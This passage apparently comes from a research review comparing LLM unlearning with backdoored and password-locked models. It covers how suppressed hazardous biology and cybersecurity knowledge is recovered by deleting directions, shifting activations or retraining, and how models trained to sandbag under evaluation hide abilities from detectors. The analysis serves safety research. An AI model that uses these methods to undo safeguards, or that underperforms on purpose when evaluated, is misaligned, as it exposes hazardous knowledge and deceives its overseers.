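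They also scored each weight for its importance to the WMDP forget set and to MMLU, then removed the weights that mattered only to the forget set. Removing 0.9% of the weights raised biology accuracy to 54.0% for the RMU model, removing 2.0% raised it to 40.4% for NPO, and removing 2.4% raised it to 50.4% for DPO. Deleting weights can't teach a model anything about pathogens, so some of the lost accuracy in all three models was due to suppression. As with the directions, the effect was smallest for NPO.

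Łucki and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which reads a model's activity without changing it, to the RMU model. Accuracy at the best layer was 31.8%, even though deleting directions recovered all of the suppressed knowledge. Similar tests had led Li and colleagues to think that RMU's forerunner did more than hide information superficially.

A direction that suppresses knowledge may be unrelated to refusing to answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal test of six unlearning methods on the biology questions, reports a clean refusal direction in only one model, which was unlearned with a variant of RMU. Removing that direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%.

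LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects forget prompts towards "I don't know" answers. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning*, an informal post from 2026, reports that LUNAR changed the weights of Llama-2-7B by a matrix close to rank one, which means that nearly all of the change writes along a single direction.

### Restoring a lost class in image classifiers

Another approach is to restore the missing activity instead of deleting a disturbance. *Suppression or Deletion* compares 12 unlearning methods this way, though on image classifiers instead of language models. The classifiers started from a vision transformer already trained on a large image collection, and were trained further to sort pictures into ten classes. Each method then had to make the model unlearn one class, either birds or gas pumps.

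A sparse autoencoder identified features specific to the lost class. The experiment then changed each of those features at one layer of the unlearned model:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

A factor of 1 would copy the original model's value, and a factor of 10 goes far beyond it. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model, a factor of 10 makes the new value 11. The unlearned model's remaining layers then classify the image. If they recognise the lost class again, the study counts the class as suppressed.

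By this test, eight of the 12 methods recovered more than 80% accuracy on the lost class in at least one of the three layers tested, for both birds and gas pumps. One of the eight was the control, a model retrained from the pretrained transformer on only the other nine classes. Its accuracy on the lost class rose from 0% to 99.6% for birds and 99.0% for gas pumps. *Suppression or Deletion* attributes this to features learned in the original pretraining, which is plausible because restarting from that checkpoint keeps what the model had already learned.

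But if the control passes so easily, a high score can't show that an unlearning method did worse than leaving the class out of the later training. The test also has a stronger form of the weakness of copied activity. It takes the added values from the original model's response to the same image and amplifies the difference tenfold, which comes close to giving the classifier the label.

Low scores are ambiguous too. A method called EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at 0% everywhere, which the study counts as genuine deletion. But if the reset layers come after the altered features, the earlier layers might still represent birds well, with nothing left to connect those features to the label. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which many methods appear to work mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with the classifier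 that uses them.

### Directions that many inputs share

Even without a single junk vector, unlearning may concentrate its effect in a small part of the model's activity. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied principal component analysis to Llama-3.1-8B. This method finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activity varies along each. On the forget set, the first few directions accounted for most of the variation in the feed-forward layers' activity. Xiao and colleagues argue that these directions represent structure shared by many inputs, such as topic and syntax, while the lower-ranked ones represent what is particular to each input.

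After gradient ascent, most of the change in activity lay along the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues then retrained the model on part of the forget set, which often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components but much less of the change along the minor ones. They found the same pattern with NPO and RMU.

They explain the difference with a simplified model of training, in which the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component is about

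1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and c·T is 0.03. Retraining then reverses about 95% of the change along the first component and only 3% along the second.

Some concentration of change is expected, because even if unlearning weakened every part of the activity by a tenth, the largest changes would be along the directions that vary most. The theory assumes that RMU's target is small compared with the dominant variation, but in Zephyr the added vector was long enough to make the activity's length increase sharply. For RMU, the measurements are therefore better evidence than the theory.

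These components also differ from the junk direction. RMU's target vector is random, so it should lie about equally along all the components. Xiao and colleagues averaged their measurements over every layer, so the pattern they found probably reflects how the rest of the network responds to the disturbance.

They used the finding to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activity and the leading components from the model's activity before computing the forget loss. Changing the activity along those directions then does little to lower the loss, so training has to change mainly the minor components. They combined MCU with two existing forget losses, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes each feed-forward output to be perpendicular to the original output. They also tested MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates.

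The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. The first number in each pair was measured after unlearning, and the second after retraining on 80% of the forget set. The test questions come from the other 20%.

| Added technique | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% → 54.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
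| CIR and MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

MCU does little by itself but usefully improves CIR. In a control, removing random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6% after retraining, no better than CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. The held-out sets are small (about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions), but MCU also reduced recovery on a third dataset and on two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. MCU isn't always the best addition. Combining MLP Breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model towards weights that small changes won't disrupt, gave 28.5% after retraining on the same cybersecurity questions.

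Xiao and colleagues also retrained unlearned models to reproduce the original model's feed-forward activity on 80% of the forget set, then tested them on the rest. In the model unlearned with gradient ascent, cybersecurity accuracy rose from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's. In the model unlearned with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU together, it rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Removal of the knowledge would produce so small a recovery, but so could suppression spread over so many minor directions that retraining on related text doesn't reverse it.

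## How the internals of backdoored and locked models compare

Some of the most detailed evidence on how a backdoor works inside a language model comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Five researchers at the French institute Inria published three studies of these triggers in 2026.

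The comparison between Gaperon and unlearned models is limited because Gaperon's triggers were learned during pretraining and redirect the model to an ability it already has. Unlearning suppresses an ability in a model that has already been trained.

### From the Latin phrase to French output

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real trigger phrases with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They ran each model on text containing a fake phrase, copied in internal activity from a run with the real one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation. In all three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

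Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, then traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, restored one component at a time, and measured

recovery = (D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

where D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A component with a recovery of 10% brings back a tenth of the switch to French on its own.

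Attention in layers 3 to 7 first moves the trigger's information to the last token position, where the model predicts the next word. Each attention component consists of many heads, which move information between positions separately, and many of them contribute here. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%.

The order of the trigger words hardly matters. Four of the five possible rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. But shuffling the tokens across word boundaries broke the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, since a sum doesn't depend on order.

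The signal stayed at the last token position from layer 8 to layer 30. Damaging that position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal has no other route. Yet linear probes that recognised ordinary French text at every layer classified the triggered activity as English through much of the second half of the network. The feed-forward component of the last layer then turned the signal into French, with a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22% on average, but its contribution varied greatly between prompts and its role is unclear.

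Noise is a crude way to disable a trigger, and in six of ten checks it made the model produce gibberish instead of English. Replacing the noise with common English words changed the result for the last layer by no more than about 3 percentage points.

### Borrowed heads and a separate path

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the backdoor uses the model's ordinary language machinery. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their effect on the trigger, and again by their effect on the output language when the context was ordinary French or German. The top ten heads in each ranking had between three and six in common. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers hijack existing language circuits, while Kulumba and colleagues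 conclude that the signal travels in a subspace separate from the ordinary language direction.

Depth explains much of the difference. The three shared heads that stand out in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, whereas the probes miss the signal mainly in layers 17 to 26. The signal could therefore pass separately through the middle layers and join the components that process ordinary language near the end. This fits another finding by Kulumba and colleagues, that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way.

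Both conclusions are weaker than they sound. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads only against other heads, so a highly ranked head could still account for little of the total effect. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, but made no significant difference for French in the two larger models. It is also hard to verify that the signal lies in a "separate" subspace, because in layers 16 to 29 different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions for French, which left no stable language axis to compare the signal with. The safer conclusion is that the model depends on a signal that ordinary language probes can't detect.

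### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the account with sparse autoencoders trained on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text, then deleted those features or strengthened them on prompts without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the larger model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream all contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Only the residual-stream features had much control over the output. Deleting a set of them lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and deleting another set lowered the German share from 92% to 0%. Strengthening one residual-stream feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. By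 contrast, deleting an attention feature that detected the French trigger perfectly had no effect, and strengthening it switched only 1% of prompts.

These interventions support the claim that the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers. Deleting the selected features at the last layer came too late to reduce the French share, which was 71% before and 77% after.

The figures are the best from many runs and come from autoencoders whose training data contained about 1% triggered text. When that share was about 0.02%, the largest drop at layer 15 was 38 percentage points for French and 5 for German.

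Strengthening the features for the German trigger almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another of their experiments an autoencoder trained without any triggered text learned a feature that made the model continue 93% of ordinary prompts in German.

Detection and control also need to be distinguished in unlearning. Ren, Dai and colleagues found that unlearned models' activity on forget questions moves away from their activity on other questions. A feature that marks this difference might play no part in blocking the answer.

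### A lock with a threshold

Password-locked models resemble unlearned ones more closely in one respect, because fine-tuning adds the lock to a finished model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured how much of the hidden ability returns when they shift a locked model's activity towards its password-present state. They trained eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. The average difference between activity with and without the password gave them a direction v at each layer. At five layers they then replaced the residual stream h with

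h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

where t is the average coordinate along v when the password is present. Setting t to zero would give ordinary directional ablation. The same t applies to every question at a given layer, so, as with ablation, it can't carry the answers.

The table shows the share of the accuracy gap that this shift closed for five of the models, along with the results of deleting the direction and of fine-tuning. The questions weren't used to train the lock, and each figure is an average over several training runs.

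| Model | Shifted to password-present value | Direction deleted | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 102% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 74% | 102% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 100% |

Across all eleven models, the shift recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and shifting along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

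Deletion is unreliable because the lock has a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate is about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stays low as the coordinate rises from −28, climbs steeply about 61% of the way to the password-present value, and then levels off. That midpoint is at

−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

Deleting the direction sets the coordinate to 0, which is less than a third of the way and below the threshold. The toy network of Samanta and colleagues similarly kept a usable score below the level needed to affect the output.

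Deleting directions restored all the biology accuracy lost after RMU but only about 45% of that lost after NPO. NPO may have removed some of the knowledge, but partial recovery doesn't establish this, because deletion recovered just 6% in the largest locked model, where the ability was intact. NPO's suppression may instead depend on a coordinate whose normal value is far from zero. Shifting an NPO model's activity to the original model's average coordinates would be a better test, but Le and colleagues didn't study unlearned models.

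They did study a model with an off-switch, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer wrongly when the prompt described an evaluation, in varied wording, and correctly otherwise. The condition is thus a kind of content, as in unlearning, and there is no key. The same kind of shift recovered 99% of the gap. A version trained to write free-form answers was harder to restore. In three of four usable runs, no shift recovered the ability without damaging the model's fluency.

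The direction depends more on how the model learned to withhold answers than on the subject of those answers. A direction computed from school science questions also restored answers to WMDP biology questions. But a direction from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in a password-locked model. Directions from locked models may therefore be of little use on unlearned models.

### When the block continues through later layers

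Le and colleagues then added representation rerouting, further training that moves the model's activity on chosen inputs, here prompts without the password, away from its usual path. The shift that had recovered 99% of the gap now recovered −11%, slightly worse than applying no shift, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The ability was still there, since accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the original ceiling, and removing the rerouting weights restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues explain that the rerouting disrupts the activity again downstream of each edit. In support, they show that a more flexible edit reproduced the unlocked activity along v almost exactly but recovered none of the ability.

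This means that a failed edit or failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that an unlearned model has lost the knowledge. RMU also disrupts internal activity but is much easier to undo, probably because it changes only three layers, usually fairly early, and pushes towards one fixed target, so later layers don't renew the disturbance.

The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. On another team's rerouted model, the shift seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the scores of the answer letters. But much of the text the model wrote with the shift was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

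### Four points of comparison

| | Gaperon's French backdoor | Password-locked models | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model detects the condition | Early attention heads assemble the phrase | Unknown | Unknown, though distinctive words are a likely cue |
| How it carries the signal | In the residual stream at one token position | Along a few related directions | For RMU, as a long added vector; otherwise unclear |
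| Where the output changes | Mostly in the last feed-forward layer | Where a coordinate passes a threshold | Early for RMU, late for gradient difference |
| Whether the ability survives | Yes | Yes | Mostly for RMU, uncertain for other methods |

The largest gap in the evidence is in the first row, because there doesn't yet seem to be a study that traces how an unlearned model recognises forget-set content. In GUARD-IT, built by Turani and colleagues, the gate is a similarity score that anyone running the system can read, but when a model is unlearned by fine-tuning, researchers have to infer the gate from the model's behaviour. Dang and colleagues found that single forget-set words can trigger it. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that training on keywords from 5% of WMDP's biology texts suppresses the topic about as well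 as training on the full texts. This shows that keywords are enough to train the suppression and suggests that the gate responds to them, but the finished gate may respond to the topic more broadly.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) traced how the original model produces each answer. It found that answers that rely on short pathways in the early and middle layers are easier to unlearn than those that rely on long pathways near the output. This helps predict which facts will resist unlearning, but circuit studies of unlearning have not yet looked for the gate. Researchers could find it with the method used on Gaperon, by replacing the topic words in a forget question and then restoring one attention head at a time to see which heads bring back the block.

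The signal probably travels differently too. Gaperon's passes through a single token position because the model has to combine a whole phrase before it can respond. RMU's loss applies to every token of the forget text, so the disturbance it causes should appear at many positions, and damaging one of them wouldn't remove it. The lock's directions overlap heavily across layers, which may be why Le and colleagues found different sets of layers that worked equally well.

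Gaperon most resembles models unlearned with gradient difference in where the output changes, because restoring the late feed-forward coefficients in those models largely restores their original output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activity on the same input before and after unlearning. The two activity vectors point in similar directions for about the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverge sharply. The paper presents this as evidence that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge largely intact.

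That pattern locates the block better than it locates the gate. If unlearning added a signal perpendicular to the original activity and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity would still be

1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Gaperon detects its trigger by layer 7, although most of the change in output comes at layer 31. An unlearned model could likewise detect a forbidden topic early without any visible drop in similarity.

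For a backdoor, we can easily check whether the original ability survives, because deleting the Latin phrase brings back the English. For unlearning, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a fact can remain in the model even when the output doesn't reveal it. The paper derives an upper limit on the information about the fact in the output, which can be very small if the final decoding step ignores the fact, and a lower limit on the information in the hidden activity, which doesn't depend on that step. But real unlearning usually changes the earlier layers too, and how much information they lose is an empirical question. Lee and colleagues' depth scores suggest that the answer varies widely by method.

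### Telling from outside that a model has been altered

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model's answers from the original's. They used RMU and NPO to unlearn WMDP's hazardous topics in four models, one with 34 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on equal numbers of answers to WMDP and MMLU questions, then tested them on answers to new prompts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on text from the RMU models, where guessing would score 50%.

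| Model | WMDP | MMLU | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

The Zephyr results fit the backdoor comparison well, because the unlearned model's text is distinguishable from the original's on the forbidden topic but almost indistinguishable elsewhere. The larger models don't fit as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, although their four models also come from different families.

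For NPO, accuracy was between 98.9% and 100% on every kind of prompt. This probably reflects damage to the models as much as unlearning. One NPO model answered a general question about public health with a string of meaningless reserved tokens, so it did not behave normally even without a trigger.

With access to the final layer's activity, the classifiers identified the RMU models at least 98% of the time, even on unrelated prompts. But they had learned from known pairs of original and unlearned models, which an outsider may not have. When Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on one model and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 99%. Distinguishing an unlearned model from its original also doesn't show that the traces are specific to unlearning, since other kinds of fine-tuning might be just as easy to detect.

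Once someone knows that a model has undergone unlearning, its uncertainty about the next token can help reveal the unlearned topic. On WMDP prompts, RMU roughly doubled Zephyr's entropy, a standard measure of this uncertainty, from 1.96 to 3.88, while NPO reduced it to almost zero. Using such signs, Chen and colleagues told forget-set prompts from others with more than 70% accuracy.

A backdoor with a rare trigger gives an outsider far fewer clues, and even access to the model's internals may not be enough to trace it. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders without any triggered text, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. They found features that control the output language but could not identify the path from trigger to output. Locked models are easier to detect if the auditor already has an example of the same kind of lock. Using a direction computed from science questions,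 Le and colleagues detected withheld answers to WMDP questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. When the model had learned to withhold answers in a different way, the AUROC fell to 0.42, no better than chance.

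## Where suppression acts when it should not, and fails to act when it should

A crude suppression mechanism should block some harmless questions and let some forbidden ones through. Neither error is enough to show that the model is backdoored, because any classifier separating hazardous biology from everything else will make mistakes near the border. The backdoor account predicts, more specifically, that a single cue can cause the block even when the rest of the prompt is unrelated to the forbidden topic.

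### One wrong option

Thaker and colleagues tested this on RMU by putting "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong options of MMLU questions. Dang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on nine unlearning methods, all applied to Zephyr-7B. One of their examples asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve, and the virus takes the place of one wrong description of the symptoms. (Their sample prompt has "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus, so it is unclear exactly which string the models saw.)

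Three of the methods, RMU, Adaptive RMU and Random Steering Vector (RSV), work on internal activity. Adaptive RMU makes the random target longer when the original activity is longer, and RSV adds a random vector to the original activity instead of replacing it. The other six methods combine DPO, NPO or SimNPO with one of two retain losses, MSE or KL. Both losses compare the model's predictions with the original model's. MSE uses the squared difference, and KL uses a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The last column of the table shows results on the same test after the team's proposed remedy, adding noise during training.

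| Method | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU with the virus as an option | The same, with noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO, KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO, KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |
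| SimNPO, KL | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| SimNPO, MSE | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |

Dang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 19.0% of the original model's score with RMU, 30.2% with Adaptive RMU and 27.8% to 58.4% with the six preference methods. DPO with MSE, for example, scored 34.9 percentage points below the original model's 59.8%, a reduction of 58.4%. For RMU and its two variants, the published reductions differ by two or three percentage points from those calculated from the accuracies, which are 20.9% for RMU and 27.6% for Adaptive RMU.

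Ordinary MMLU scores did not reveal the problem. The two DPO models scored almost the same on unaltered questions, but adding the virus lowered one to 40.8% and the other to chance. MSE did less harm with NPO and KL did less harm with DPO, so neither retain loss was consistently better. The team also weighted the two losses differently, so the difference may not come from the losses themselves. How badly a gate misfires seems to depend on training details whose effects the usual benchmarks don't measure.

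RMU did much better here than in the test by Thaker and colleagues, where its accuracy fell to nearly random, although both teams used Zephyr-7B. The length of RMU's random target may explain the difference, because Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as they made the target longer. They recommend unlearning at an early layer because targets in deeper layers have to be longer to be effective.

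### A trigger word or a blurred boundary

The odd option didn't lower the original model's performance, but unlearning may have made the models fragile to unusual text in general. A simple control is to insert an equally out-of-place term from an unrelated field, such as the name of a mineral, and compare the drops in performance. If the mineral's name lowers performance as much as the virus's name does, then the virus's name isn't a trigger.

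Another experiment by Dang and colleagues comes close to this control. They took two-word phrases from the forget documents and measured how similar each phrase was in meaning to the document it came from. When used as wrong options, the more similar phrases did more harm than the less similar ones. General fragility doesn't easily explain this, since all the phrases came from the same documents. But we would also expect a topic classifier with a blurred boundary to make the harm increase gradually with similarity.

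The length of the phrase better distinguishes the two possibilities. The table shows accuracy on the altered MMLU questions for four of the nine methods, using phrases typical of their documents.

| Method | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words | 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.7% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 41.8% |
| DPO, KL | 48.3% | 42.4% | 39.8% | 35.9% |
| NPO, KL | 25.2% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| DPO, MSE | 27.4% | 26.1% | 29.1% | 32.6% |

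RMU, Adaptive RMU, RSV, DPO with KL and NPO with MSE got steadily worse as the phrase grew, as expected if a classifier were weighing all the evidence about the topic. NPO with KL, DPO with MSE and both versions of SimNPO had already fallen to between 25% and 34% after two words. Their scores stayed flat with longer phrases, but that isn't informative because they had little room to fall further. "Trigger" is a fair description for these four models because two words in a wrong option were enough to lower their scores, even though most MMLU questions still had nothing to do with biosecurity or cybersecurity.

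Comparing the damage across MMLU's 57 subjects would test this further. A trigger word should do about as much damage in a law question as in a biology question, but a blurred boundary should do the most damage in biology, where questions are already close to the forbidden topic.

Separate evidence suggests that these nine models still contain the suppressed knowledge. When Dang and colleagues deleted one direction per layer, computed from biology text, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26.5–29.4% to 55.1–64.8%, compared with 64.5% for the original model. As in the Gemma-2-2B replication, directions computed from cybersecurity text also raised biology accuracy, to 46.4–61.7%.

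The two NPO models here recovered to 62.4% and 61.0%, or more than 90% of the loss, compared with about 45% in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues. The earlier result may therefore reflect one particular NPO model more than NPO in general.

### Training the model to tolerate noise

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called Random Noise Augmentation. It adds a little random noise to the original model's activity at one layer on retain text, and the model in training learns to match the noisy version. They expect this to make forget-set words stand out less and so work less reliably as triggers.

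On average, the noise recovered 66.3% of the accuracy lost to the virus option for RMU and its variants, and 51.7% for the preference methods. Recovery for individual methods ranged from 18.5% for NPO with MSE to 91.4% for DPO with MSE. The averages are biased upward because the team tried many noise levels for each method and reported the best.

The benefit didn't always extend to other words. With phrases from the forget documents, noise training made RMU slightly worse at all four phrase lengths, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. It helped the preference methods in nearly every case, and raised DPO with MSE from 27.4% to 52.0% on two-word phrases.

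If noise makes a gate less sensitive, more forbidden answers should get through, and there is slight evidence of this. With the noise levels used for the virus test, average accuracy on the WMDP questions rose for all nine methods, though only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The trade-off was most extreme with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off some activity in training. Dropout raised NPO with MSE to 58.7% on the altered questions, but that model scored 51.9% on WMDP, so it had hardly unlearned anything.

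Dang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They estimate the probability that a forget-set word fails to raise the loss in a model trained with noise as

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + G))

where η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and G compares how steeply the loss changes with the word present and without it. If the two variances are equal and G is 1, P is about 0.35. Making the noise variance four times as large raises it to 0.42. However much noise there is, P never exceeds one half. (The proof adds two lengths where its own variances call for the square root of the sum of their squares. Correcting this lowers 0.35 to 0.30 but leaves the limit unchanged.)

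The limit is "half the time" only because, with enough noise, the noise alone determines whether the loss goes up or down, and either is equally likely. The derivation also assumes the noise is present when the model answers a question, although the method adds it only in training. For both reasons, the case for the remedy depends on the experiments.

The derivation also assumes that the effect of a forget-set word is random noise that averages to zero. This fits poorly with the backdoor account, in which a word that triggered RMU's payload should push the activity in one fixed direction. To support the assumption, Dang and colleagues plot the changes in activity along their two main directions of variation and find them centred near zero. But the usual way of finding those directions starts by subtracting the average, which would centre the plot on zero whatever the word did. A better test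 would measure the average shift along RMU's random target. If that shift is clearly positive when a forget-set word appears in a harmless question, the word has triggered the payload.

### When the payload has a meaning

RMU's random target makes errors of this kind hard to notice unless they produce a wrong answer. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced it with directions that correspond to recognisable behaviour. They trained a linear classifier to tell two sets of prompts apart from the original model's activity, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used the classifier's weights as a unit vector w. The forget loss then pulls the activity on forget text towards

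z_ref + c·w

where z_ref is the original activity and c sets the size of the push. The retain loss is the same as RMU's.

This unlearned the hazardous material about as well as a random direction did, but the behaviour also appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. After unlearning with the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of a set of harmless everyday instructions, compared with 3.8% for the original model and 4.8% for a model unlearned with a random direction. Zephyr-7B's refusal rate rose from 8.6% to 37.5% with the refusal direction, but only to 9.6% with a random one. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method is crude, but it can hardly account for a rise from 4% to 100%.

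Other directions had similar effects. A direction for positive sentiment made Zephyr label 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. When Zephyr unlearned hazardous biology using a direction computed from prompts that ask for a country's capital, its accuracy at naming capitals rose from 24.6% to 69.0%, even though the test prompts contained only the country's name.

A backdoor should stay dormant on prompts like these, so the results are evidence against a close parallel between unlearned and backdoored models. The gate may open on many more prompts than it seems to. The retain set contains only encyclopedia text, so nothing in training directly prevents the new direction from appearing in a chat. Or the gate may work fairly well but let a little of the payload through on all prompts, with a small push towards refusal being enough to change the answer. Measuring the activity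 along w on harmless prompts would show which explanation is right.

Models unlearned with a random direction may leak just as much. Their normal refusal rate doesn't rule this out, because a small push in a meaningless direction would usually have no visible effect. Standard benchmarks could also miss a leak in a meaningful direction. The Llama model that refused every harmless instruction still scored 62.5% on MMLU, only 1.3 points below the original. Leaks like this might also contribute to Hong and colleagues' finding that unlearning changes answers to unrelated questions.

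Unlearning training does suppress hazardous knowledge somewhat selectively. When the team instead added truthfulness directions to the original models' activations on every prompt, without any training, the models' behaviour changed, but their scores on WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and MMLU (general knowledge) either stayed the same or fell together. Unlearning evidently limits the loss of correct answers to hazardous topics more tightly than it limits the new behaviour.

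### Words that the model stops using

The other kind of error is to let a forbidden answer through. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied it with a method called UNPACT, which estimates how much each token in a prompt contributes to the answer. For token i, the contribution is

C(i) = LP(full prompt) − LP(prompt without token i)

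where LP is the log-probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the prompt's key tokens.

When asked what pay rise nurses and other health workers in Scotland had accepted from April 2023, one model answered 6.5% before unlearning, and words such as "rise" and "Scotland" contributed strongly to its answer. After unlearning, it answered 7%, and those words no longer contributed strongly. The team repeated this comparison with six unlearning methods and three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On questions about news articles, unlearned models kept roughly the same key tokens for about 69% of the questions they still got right, but for only 35% of those they now got wrong. For the Harry Potter books the figures were 50% and 28%, and for WMDP's biology questions 24% and 18%.

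Zhang, Qian and their colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. The measurements don't establish this, because the method identifies the words that support whatever answer the model gives. When the answer changes from 6.5% to 7%, those words are likely to change too, whatever caused the error. A model that had truly lost the fact would also stop using "Scotland" to retrieve it.

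In their second, more informative experiment, they took questions that only the original model had answered correctly. They left the unlearned model's weights alone and changed the prompt to draw attention to the original key tokens. On average, this recovered the right answer to 51% of the news questions, 31% of the Harry Potter questions and 54% of the WMDP questions. Sampling several answers to the unchanged prompt recovered 34%, 15% and 31%.

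The WMDP figure is the weakest evidence of the three. The team tried different subsets of the key tokens for each question, so the model had several chances to answer correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has a 58% chance of being right at least once in three tries. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the news and Harry Potter questions, where the model has to write the answer itself. Even there, a comparison with a control model that had never read the texts would make the result more convincing.

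Emphasizing a trigger should strengthen the block, so these recoveries seem to contradict the idea that forget-set words act as triggers, but the two findings may concern different words. Dang and colleagues tested distinctive terms and phrases from the forget documents, while UNPACT's key tokens include words such as "what" and "rise" that help specify which fact the question is about. Adding text also makes the prompt less like the text used in unlearning, so the gate might not activate. Repeating the test with emphasis on irrelevant words would show whether the key tokens matter or any added text would have the same effect.

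RMU fits the trigger account better than the other methods do. Emphasis recovered only 9.5% of the news answers and 14.3% of the Harry Potter answers after RMU, compared with about 70% of the news answers after NPO. These percentages may rest on few questions; 9.5%, for example, is what 2 out of 21 would give. On WMDP, emphasis recovered 63.4% of the answers after RMU, but lucky guesses matter most on that test.

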